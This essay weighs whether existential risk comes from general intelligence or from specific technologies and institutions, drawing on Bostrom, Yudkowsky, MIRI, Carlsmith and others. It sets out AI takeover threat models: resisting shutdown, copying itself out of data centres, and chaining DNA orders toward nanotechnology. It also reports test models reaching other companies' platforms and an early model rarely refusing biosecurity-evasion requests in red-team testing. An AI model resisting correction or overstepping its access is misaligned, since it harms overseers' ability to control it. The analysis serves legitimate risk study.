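# Should existential-risk concern focus on general intelligence or on specific technologies?

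## What the disagreement is about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another loss that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Academic work on the subject took shape in the early 2000s, and researchers still disagree about where the danger starts. Some say it starts with general intelligence, and so above all with artificial intelligence (AI) that might one day plan better than people. Others point to particular technologies, such as engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, or to the governments, companies and laboratories that build and run them. The disagreement matters because funders and legislators can't give every danger the same attention.

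In an invented case, a small group decides to start a pandemic. One member has some laboratory training but not enough, so an AI system fills in what she doesn't know and helps her plan the work. The group orders genetic material from a supplier that never checks what its customers are making. Nobody inspects the laboratory. The virus spreads faster than health authorities respond, and most people on Earth die.

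The plot would have failed without the AI, but also if nobody had worked out how to engineer viruses or if the supplier had checked the order. Since the disaster needed all three, looking for a single cause doesn't help. It is more useful to ask which disasters would remain after somebody fixed one of them. If every supplier checked every order, would a clever enough planner find another way to get the materials? If the AI refused to help, would the group recruit a trained virologist?

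Parts of the story are realistic enough that AI companies let outsiders test for them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got early access on 26 October 2026 to the newest flagship model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its testers asked for help in evading screening, with the separate filters for dangerous biology switched off. An early version of the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. These results are evidence of the model's willingness to help, but little evidence of whether its help would have enabled a group to cause a pandemic. Like the invented case, they also leave open what the cause of the danger is. Different people will point to the model that was ready to answer,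 the state of biology that makes an answer useful, or the outside check, which took eighteen days and ended four days before release.

On the intelligence view, the virus hardly matters, because a mind that plans better than its opponents will find or build whatever means the situation offers, perhaps a virus this time and an attack on computer networks the next. People who hold this view worry less about the group in the story, who are ordinary humans with a good adviser, than about a later AI that has its own aims and chooses how to pursue them.

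Suppose someone uses an AI's advice to make a virus that kills everyone. People who focus on specific technologies attribute the deaths to the virus, which needs no intelligence to spread. They judge a technology by how much harm it can do, and by how few people, with how little money and training, could use it to cause that harm. For them, the AI's role depends on uplift, which means how much a technology raises a person's ability to do something, compared with doing it without that technology. If the uplift was small, removing the AI would change little, because a competent microbiologist could have made the virus anyway. The AI was dangerous if the uplift was large, but because of what it could tell people about viruses rather than because of its general intelligence.

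Someone who holds the institutions view asks who sold the genetic material, who released an AI with weak safeguards, and why no one inspected the laboratory. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and whether they kill people depends on who controls them, what those in control stand to gain, and who can stop them. The same is true of viruses and AI. On this view, a badly run world will eventually have a disaster with some technology, so it is a mistake to focus on any particular one.

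The disagreement is over which risks deserve the most concern, and which measures would still help if the next danger took an unfamiliar form. A person can hold both concerns, fearing highly intelligent machines while also wanting DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

### The terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. His examples of personal harms that people don't recover from are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with harm of this kind. People with brain injuries or life sentences are still alive, and humanity could likewise survive but lose its future, for instance under a tyranny that never ended.

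A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large global harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom draws the line strictly, counting even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as recoverable, though he adds that this makes neither acceptable. A virus that killed a third of all people would be among the worst events in history but might still be catastrophic rather than existential. It is therefore harder to show that a technology threatens humanity with harm it could never recover from than to show that it could kill on a huge scale.

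Bostrom also explained why arguments about existential risk are hard to settle. People learned to handle car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and nobody could apply the lesson afterward. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and people can look at the same facts and still disagree widely.

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. A person can cook dinner in a kitchen they have never seen and then help a child with fractions, while a pocket calculator can help only with the fractions. Superintelligence means a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but it would outperform people in almost every domain, including strategy and persuasion, as decisively as a calculator outperforms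 them at arithmetic.

An agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps and chooses its own actions. For example, a good travel agent whose customer wants to be in Rome by Friday picks the flights and finds another if the airline cancels. A tool, such as a dishwasher, performs a task that a person sets and pursues no goal beyond it. The same AI model can be close to either. It is a tool when someone has it translate a letter, and more like an agent when someone leaves it to work on a software project overnight.

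The operator is the person or organisation that runs a technology and has the job of controlling it, like the driver of a car or the airline that flies a plane. They are still the operator if they fail to control it, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

The leading AI systems now do a wide range of skilled work, and their makers no longer treat some of their dangerous abilities as hypothetical. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released within ten days that month. OpenAI had already declared the start of an "AGI era" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) with its September model, GPT-6 Astra, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports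 that OpenAI rates the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity on its own risk scale and High for biology and chemistry. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. In OpenAI's internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new model got a target to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the September model. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved any of the fifteen hardest challenges. SecureBio found it highly capable in biology, but not distinctly better than earlier models. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles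 to work out what the user wanted. Controlling these systems also remains an unsolved problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which test versions of their models got into other companies' platforms online, and OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resuming after it had cut off their internet access.

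### How AI came to be one item on a list

The worry about intelligent machines is older than the lists of hazards that now include it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, meaning one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, since it could design its own successors, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop that condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it. By 1970 Good doubted simple remedies. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser writing as lukeprog (2012), quotes his reply to the proposal to keep a hand on the power switch,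 which was that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, suggest paying them well, and later replace them with robots.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger that involves no superior mind. He later helped to calm alarm about such machines in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented as an answer to an "overactive fear of grey goo".

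In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, named genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as the dangerous technologies of the new century. He gave two reasons. The first is that the products of all three can copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. The second is that they put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. He included intelligent robots for much the same reasons as engineered viruses, not because of their intelligence.

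Joy's essay goes beyond that argument. His unease began in 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict in a hotel bar that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and Joy was most troubled by a passage quoted in it, which turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The passage describes two possible futures. In one, people depend on machines so completely that switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a tiny elite controls the machines and considers everybody else superfluous. The second future is plainly a problem of institutions, because the machines do what their owners want and the danger comes from the owners. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

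Bostrom catalogued such worries two years later. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by how probable he thought them, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, just ahead of a genetically engineered biological agent. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. The superintelligence entry is one paragraph, shorter than the entries on nanotechnology and nuclear war.

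*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection by 26 academics, kept the hazard-by-hazard format. Edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, it covers AI, biological and nuclear warfare, nanotechnology, climate change, lasting totalitarian rule, asteroid impacts and gamma-ray bursts.

In 2023 the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to the attention this gave to AI as an independent actor, especially when it came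 from people who had put billions into the companies building it. The signatures show that many well-informed people took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed on its source, since someone could sign out of fear of either a superintelligence or a terrorist using a chatbot.

Most of these lists treat AI as one hazard among several, which the intelligence view disputes. On this view, a superintelligent AI could use the other hazards, such as pathogens and nuclear weapons, and would look for another means if those were blocked. Defenders of the lists reply that the other hazards could also cause a catastrophe without a superintelligent AI. The top two entries in Bostrom's ranking, misused nanotechnology and nuclear war, don't require a machine more intelligent than its owners.

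## The case that intelligence itself is the danger

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) has a chapter on AI beside those on asteroids and nuclear war, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it, thought AI was different in kind from other technologies. He is a researcher at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly capable AI. He drafted the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), when he could find no major work on the subject to cite. He objected to placing AI on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy because AI might start doing its own engineering, which a skyscraper can't do however tall it gets.

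MIRI's *The Problem* is the institute's current statement of the argument. The reasoning of the two texts runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other species because they think better, not because they are stronger.
2. Every technology, including every weapon, is a product of that thinking.
3. A system that thinks much better than people could therefore find or invent means that nobody has listed.
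4. A system that capable would pursue goals persistently, and its makers don't know how to give it the goals they intend.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and by a system that nobody has switched off or altered. People would be in the way.
6. The danger therefore lies in the system that does the choosing. Taking away one of its means, such as a particular virus, would leave it looking for others.

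A person can accept the claims about human history and still doubt the ones about machines.

### Thinking as the source of other powers

Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate the threat because the word "intelligence" makes them think of a starving professor with a very high IQ, which seems to count for less in a real conflict than a gun or a fortune. But guns and money are themselves products of intelligence. He wanted readers to compare humans with other species instead of with one another, and on that scale Einstein and the village idiot are at almost the same point. Early humans had no impressive teeth or claws, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day drive tanks, but "we invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves," he wrote. Persuasion, leadership and long-term strategy also depend on the brain, so a machine that surpassed people in general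 intelligence would be better at those too.

This is good evidence that general intelligence can overwhelm creatures that lack it, but weaker evidence about what would happen between people and something smarter. A wolf can't learn how a gun works, whereas humans can study an opponent and copy its inventions. By Yudkowsky's own account, our brains are also much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, when nobody had a gun, so a good part of our advantage over lions is knowledge that people slowly built up and passed on. An AI that has learned from human writing starts with much of that knowledge. The comparison with lions doesn't show how much further better thinking would take it.

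### Optimisation power

People who hold the intelligence view often say that a hostile superintelligence would win while declining to say how, because they think someone can be confident about the result of a process without knowing its steps. Yudkowsky explained this with the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict where you will end up without being able to predict any of the turns, because you know where your friend is trying to go. A strong chess player is unpredictable in the same way, since anyone who could foresee all the moves would have to play at least as well.

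Optimisation power is how strongly a process steers the world into outcomes that rank high by its own standard. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to put a number on it. First rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

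optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A panel of ten switches, each either up or down, has 1,024 possible settings. If only one setting opens a safe, and a system that ranks an open safe above everything else finds it, the share of settings that do at least as well is 1/1,024. The optimisation power is then 10 bits, one for each switch the system had to get right. If four settings opened the safe, the share would be 1/256 and the optimisation power 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share. *How to measure optimisation power* puts a one-in-a-million result at 19.9 bits, but expresses doubt that the definition is rigorous, because it doesn't specify what counts as a random try.

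The doubt is serious because the number depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the simple count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least as well if the system had done nothing. A commenter on that post pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Somebody has to decide how likely the taco was in each place before calculating anything, and most of the difficulty is in that decision. A ranking also hides how much better one outcome is than another. A system that achieves the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether that outcome was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

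One reader of Yudkowsky's original post asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. A large company or a government can score many bits of optimisation power without being a superintelligence, so a high score alone doesn't show that intelligence is the danger. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is efficient optimisation across many domains.

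The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built that breadth into their definition. In 2007 they wrote that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's scores across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler environments count for more, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. A chess program does very well in one environment but badly in nearly all others, so its universal intelligence is low. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no general method finds the shortest description of an environment.

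Neither measure shows whether a system is dangerous. A system that cures a disease and one that spreads it could have equal optimisation power, since the measure uses each system's own ranking of outcomes. Universal intelligence leaves out what an agent would aim at if left to itself, because the environments supply the goals. Both measures also ignore how much computing power a system uses, so one that needs a warehouse full of computers can score the same as one that runs on a laptop.

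### From ability to motive

Yudkowsky used the term "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. One of his examples was the inference that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could. He also warned against predicting what "AIs" in general will want, writing that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

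The argument therefore needs an account of goals, and its defenders rely on two claims. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formalised in 2012, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically be kind, but that alone is no reason to expect conflict with people. Defenders find that reason in the instrumental convergence thesis, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed. It holds that highly intelligent systems with very different final goals would still share instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to their final ones, such as acquiring resources, improving themselves and staying in operation. For example, a system built to cure malaria and one built to count grains of sand would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because they could then no longer pursue their goals.

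MIRI explains the idea with Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish plays to win against every opponent, and when something blocks its plan, it changes the plan but keeps the same aim. It captures pieces without hating them. MIRI expects the same persistence from any AI that can complete long projects in an unpredictable world, because a system that gave up at each obstacle couldn't complete them. If the AI's task is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, like a wall, and so is anyone who tries to change its goal. People also depend on air, water, food and sunlight, all of which an AI could put to other uses.

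In MIRI's view, developers can't avoid the danger by choosing a better goal, because they don't know how to instil one. Training selects for behaviour, and an AI can behave well under observation without having the goal its developers intended. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nourishing food but now leads many to junk food.

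Stockfish is an imperfect example because it can only choose chess moves, so it never tries to stop anyone from closing the program. The argument applies only to a system that can interfere with its operators and can work out that doing so would help with its task. AI agents can now interfere in some ways. The incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other companies' platforms are evidence that an AI can overstep its limits. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems seek resources or survival regardless of their task, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts highly intelligent systems would.

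### The intelligence explosion

AI would be less worrying if it stopped improving at about the human level. I. J. Good expected machines to go further by designing their own successors, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say such an explosion would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

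In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and sustains itself otherwise. The team added layers of uranium and graphite slowly and steadily, but the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly once the average reached one.

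Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning, with invented figures, to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement led to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement would produce a chain of about 1,700 and then the process would stop. If each led to 1.0006, the number would grow without limit. The figures differ by about 0.12 per cent, so a small change in an AI's ability could make a very large difference to the outcome.

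The analogy doesn't show whether AI research would fall above or below one. Improvements may get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or what a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, as a set of open questions.

An AI might also outpace people just by running faster. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary humans. Each would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter, but it argues that good planners need fewer experiments. Software developers can test several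 designs a day, while designers of space probes, whose tests are slow and expensive, plan carefully and run simulations so that they need fewer tests.

The intelligence view doesn't depend on an explosion, since a superintelligence that took fifty years to arrive could still have dangerous goals. But an explosion would leave people less time to respond. With decades of gradual progress, they could watch what AI systems did and block each new way of causing harm as it appeared. If the change took weeks, they would have only the defences they had already built against dangers they had foreseen.

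### Chaining capabilities

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box and able to affect the outside world only through alien tentacles that move very slowly. The people inside would put all their creativity into building something faster outside. He argued that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would be in the same position, because it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds but have to act through human hands. It would look for the shortest path to "rapid infrastructure", his term for the means to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale.

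In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI first solves the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The AI designs proteins for particular jobs and emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then gets someone to mix the products, through payment or trickery. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that helps to build better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology in the form of machines that manipulate individual atoms and can copy themselves. He guessed that this might take about a week.

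Yudkowsky used the story to show that an AI could combine abilities that are weak on their own. He didn't offer it as a forecast, and he expected that a smarter mind would think of a better way. A hacker who can't break into a computer directly may use one small flaw to reach another, and use the second to take over the machine. An AI might likewise combine some knowledge of biology, an email account and a little money, and try a different combination if somebody blocked that one. Nanotechnology suited the example because its operations are fast and atoms are available everywhere, but Yudkowsky noted that there might be other routes.

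The writer of the forum post *For FAI* ("FAI" is short for "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI built with benign motives) had some background in materials science and thought the nanotechnology example damaged the argument. The writer was fully convinced that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth, but by manipulating humans, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. Arranging atoms at will seemed about as feasible as building any Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. A commenter had always read nanotechnology as one example among a dozen, and argued that with so many options, at least one would quite likely work.

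Having more routes to power adds little to an AI's chance of success unless those routes would fail for different reasons. Suppose an AI had twelve routes, each with a 10% chance of success. If the chances were independent, at least one route would work in 72% of cases. If all twelve depended on the same months of laboratory work going unnoticed, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would still be 10%.

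### AlphaFold and the 2008 scenario

Part of the scenario's first step has since happened. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. AlphaFold is a narrow system that predicts structures and doesn't make plans or send emails. No self-copying molecular machines have followed. A critic can fairly say that Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence with this ability, but it arrived in a tool that people have used for ordinary research.

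Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would probably reply that the scenario also needs a planner. AlphaFold had no goal that nanotechnology would help it achieve, and predicting the shape of one protein is easier than designing many new ones that work together as a machine. If such tools already exist when a superintelligent agent arrives, the agent will have less to invent. MIRI cites protein structure prediction as support for its own view for a different reason, saying that AI spent little or no time at the level of the best humans on this task before surpassing them.

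The reply succeeds as a defence of the scenario. Yudkowsky described what an extremely fast and capable agent might do, and since nobody has built one, the absence of nanotechnology doesn't refute him. But AlphaFold does count against the assumption that powerful abilities will first appear inside a mind ready to exploit them. People have had years to work with protein prediction before any superintelligence exists, which gives them time both to build defences and to misuse it. The particular technology therefore matters more than it does in Yudkowsky's scenario.

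AlphaFold also shows how hard the intelligence view is to test. If any example can be replaced with another, the failure of one never counts against the argument. Better evidence would come from settings where AI already plans better than people, such as a limited contest in which designers try to block every route to a goal. The intelligence view would be strengthened if the AI kept finding routes the designers had missed, and weakened if it usually ran out of routes.

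### Two senses of intelligence

In a 2021 paper, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticized the logic of the argument. They reduced it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. They argued that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon considered rewriting each premise to match the other and tentatively concluded that neither repair works.

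Müller and Cannon illustrated the charge with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear AI readily suppose that it would realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon asked why the same machine would never realise that killing everyone is bad, or that winning at Go might not be worth it. They thought it seemed arbitrary to assume that its reasoning would stop just before that point.

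The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. Häggström (2021) agreed in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could think about ethics. He imagined one that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge goals only by how many paperclips they would produce, and switching would produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Telling it that murder breaks the Ten Commandments would change nothing, because it could agree and still not care about the commandments.

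Häggström allowed for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip-maker adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise it a large number of paperclips if it did. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also accepted that his reply fails if any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and obey them. That would require three disputed claims to be true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that an agent who knows them will act on them. He was sceptical but didn't rule this out, and he admitted that his reasoning was partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe for humans. If morality demanded as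 much pleasure as possible, the superintelligence might replace people with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently, a possibility that Bostrom had already discussed.

Häggström's answer to the charge of ambiguity is more convincing than the charge itself. The argument works even if the machine understands ethics, as long as it doesn't act on that understanding, and some people are already like that. His defence is less convincing as a description of real AI systems. It assumes a single fixed goal, whereas a system that learned from human writing might have muddled and changeable aims, as people do. Häggström sees people's changing aims as a sign that they are confused about their goals, but he gives no strong reason why an AI couldn't be confused about its goals too.

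The argument also does not establish how large the risk is. Häggström puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### Whether intelligence endangers its owners

MIRI and Häggström both locate the danger in an AI with the wrong goals, but David Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, locates it in general intelligence itself. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), he argues that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that produces threats to the survival of the species that has it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without endangering themselves. Humans acquired nuclear arsenals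 and the ability to engineer pathogens in only 300,000 years. Klotz's explanation is that a species that can change its environment so deeply will make changes whose effects it can't predict or control. An AI with good goals would have the same ability, so he expects it to carry the same danger.

Klotz also reviews how animals fared in mass extinctions. Small bodies and varied diets helped species survive the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but palaeontologists don't list large brains among the factors that helped. He cites research that found larger-brained mammals at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them slowly. These findings suggest that intelligence has costs and doesn't protect a species from everything, but they don't show that it creates new dangers, which is the claim that matters for AI.

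Klotz bases that claim on one species, humans, which hasn't gone extinct. His comparison with horseshoe crabs is also uneven, because it sets a whole group of related genera against a single species. If he included our relatives and ancestors, the human side would be far older than 300,000 years. His long-lived examples are also all survivors. Nearly every extinct species lacked general intelligence too, so lacking it can't be much of a guarantee of survival.

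Human history fits Klotz's conclusion poorly. By his dates, humans lived for about 290,000 years before they farmed, and for nearly all the time since, they had no means of destroying themselves. Their brains changed little in the last ten thousand years, while their knowledge, numbers and political organisation changed enormously. General intelligence was necessary for nuclear weapons but not sufficient. Klotz concedes that 300,000 years is far too short to judge whether general intelligence is a viable long-run strategy.

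General intelligence can endanger the species that has it, as it did when humans used it to build the bomb. But we can't infer from one species how often this happens, or whether a more intelligent species would do worse. Such a species would invent more powerful technologies, but it may also foresee more of their consequences, and nobody knows which ability would grow faster. Besides AI, Klotz mostly lists threats from particular technologies and their side effects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. If he is right, people who fear intelligence should worry about these threats even if no AI ever has aims of its own.

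## The claim that only technologies able to outthink their operators threaten everyone

Klotz's list of threats includes bombs and viruses, which can't think. A bolder form of the intelligence view excludes them, because it holds that a technology threatens everyone only if it could outthink its operators. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses might still kill enormous numbers of people, but on this view somebody would eventually contain them, because they can't plan around people's responses.

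The claim has no standard version. Its parts come from a 1960 article on automation, an online argument about chimpanzees and recent interviews about superintelligence, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Where the claim comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", we should make quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

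Wiener worried mainly about speed, which an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) also identifies as his most basic reason for expecting technology to escape control. A driver may hit a wall before she can react to seeing it, and a machine may likewise finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener thought this could happen even with machines no more intelligent than people. On that reading, his warning also covers a nuclear missile, which nobody can call back after launch.

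Wiener came closer to the claim when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. A slave owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and also completely obedient, and Wiener thought no owner could have both. He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved to duller Romans must have ended up directing their masters. As machines grew more capable, they might come to dominate people in the same way. He already had a small example in programs that learned to play draughts, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

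In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people argue about AI risk, one commenter doubted that AI was a special danger unless it had advanced nanotechnology, since a large solar storm could also wreck the world's infrastructure. Another replied that it was a mistake to go through an AI's possible methods one by one. A chimpanzee could list every way it imagined humans attacking chimpanzees, find nothing alarming and conclude that humans were harmless. The second commenter called a greater-than-human intelligence the greatest existential risk because, by definition, people couldn't find a way to stop it once it was out of control.

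The sceptic answered that many "dumb risks" could wipe people out too. The defender of the chimpanzee comparison agreed, but replied that only a superhuman intelligence with different desires from ours was certain to do so. That reply concedes that other things could end humanity. It also relies heavily on the words "by definition". If "superintelligence" just means a system that beats every defence, then no defence works, but nobody has shown that a real system would be like that. A system could outperform the best humans at nearly every cognitive task and still lose because somebody cut its power before it had copied itself anywhere else.

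Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he points out, but they never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence isn't enough by itself. Chimpanzees also did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces AI. The second objection matters more, but that control helps only if people use it well, and Carlsmith gives many reasons to think they may not.

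Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the most direct comparison with other dangers when he called superintelligence "more lethal than a nuclear exchange" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all? (with Nate Soares)* (2025). Asked why people couldn't simply unplug a hostile AI, he replied that a real superintelligence wouldn't let anyone know there was a problem until it was too late. It might already have left the data centre where its operators thought it was, or made smaller versions of itself for computers that nobody knew could run AI. He also said that scientists' first theories are always a little wrong, and that they can correct them after a failure with most technologies but not with superintelligence.

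People who cite these arguments may have any of three claims in mind:

- Only a technology that can outthink its operators could end humanity.
- Other technologies could end humanity too, but people could in principle defend themselves against all of them. No defence would hold against a technology that can outthink its operators.
- Several technologies could end humanity, and one that can outthink its operators is the worst of them.

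A virus that killed everyone would refute the claim that only technologies able to outthink their operators could end humanity. It wouldn't refute the claim about defences, because people might have stopped the virus if they had prepared enough protective equipment. It also wouldn't settle which technology is worst, since that depends partly on how likely each disaster is.

### Why a thinking opponent is harder to stop

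A minefield can kill anyone who walks across it, but it gets safer as people map it, because the mines don't move in response. An enemy who gets the map can lay new mines on the paths it marks as safe, so people's knowledge then protects them less.

Carlsmith made the same distinction between a nuclear accident and a power-seeking AI. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI that had lost its operators' trust and wanted to keep running would work against them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds oil spills to the comparison and calls such AIs "uniquely adversarial". They might, for instance, make backup copies of themselves in case people switched some off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise treats this resistance as unique among technologies.

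"Uniquely" is accurate for a technology considered on its own, since a bomb doesn't resist being dismantled, but not for a technology together with its users, since an army with bombs will resist. Carlsmith also granted that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" are a closer match than contamination because they actively copy themselves, though he thought they lacked the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

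Carlsmith thought AI was different because it would resist correction. He accepted that an AI that didn't seek power could do a lot of harm, but thought people would probably notice and stop it, because it wouldn't fight to keep whatever power it had. He would therefore worry less about a very intelligent system that always let people switch it off than about a somewhat less intelligent one that didn't.

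### A hundred routes

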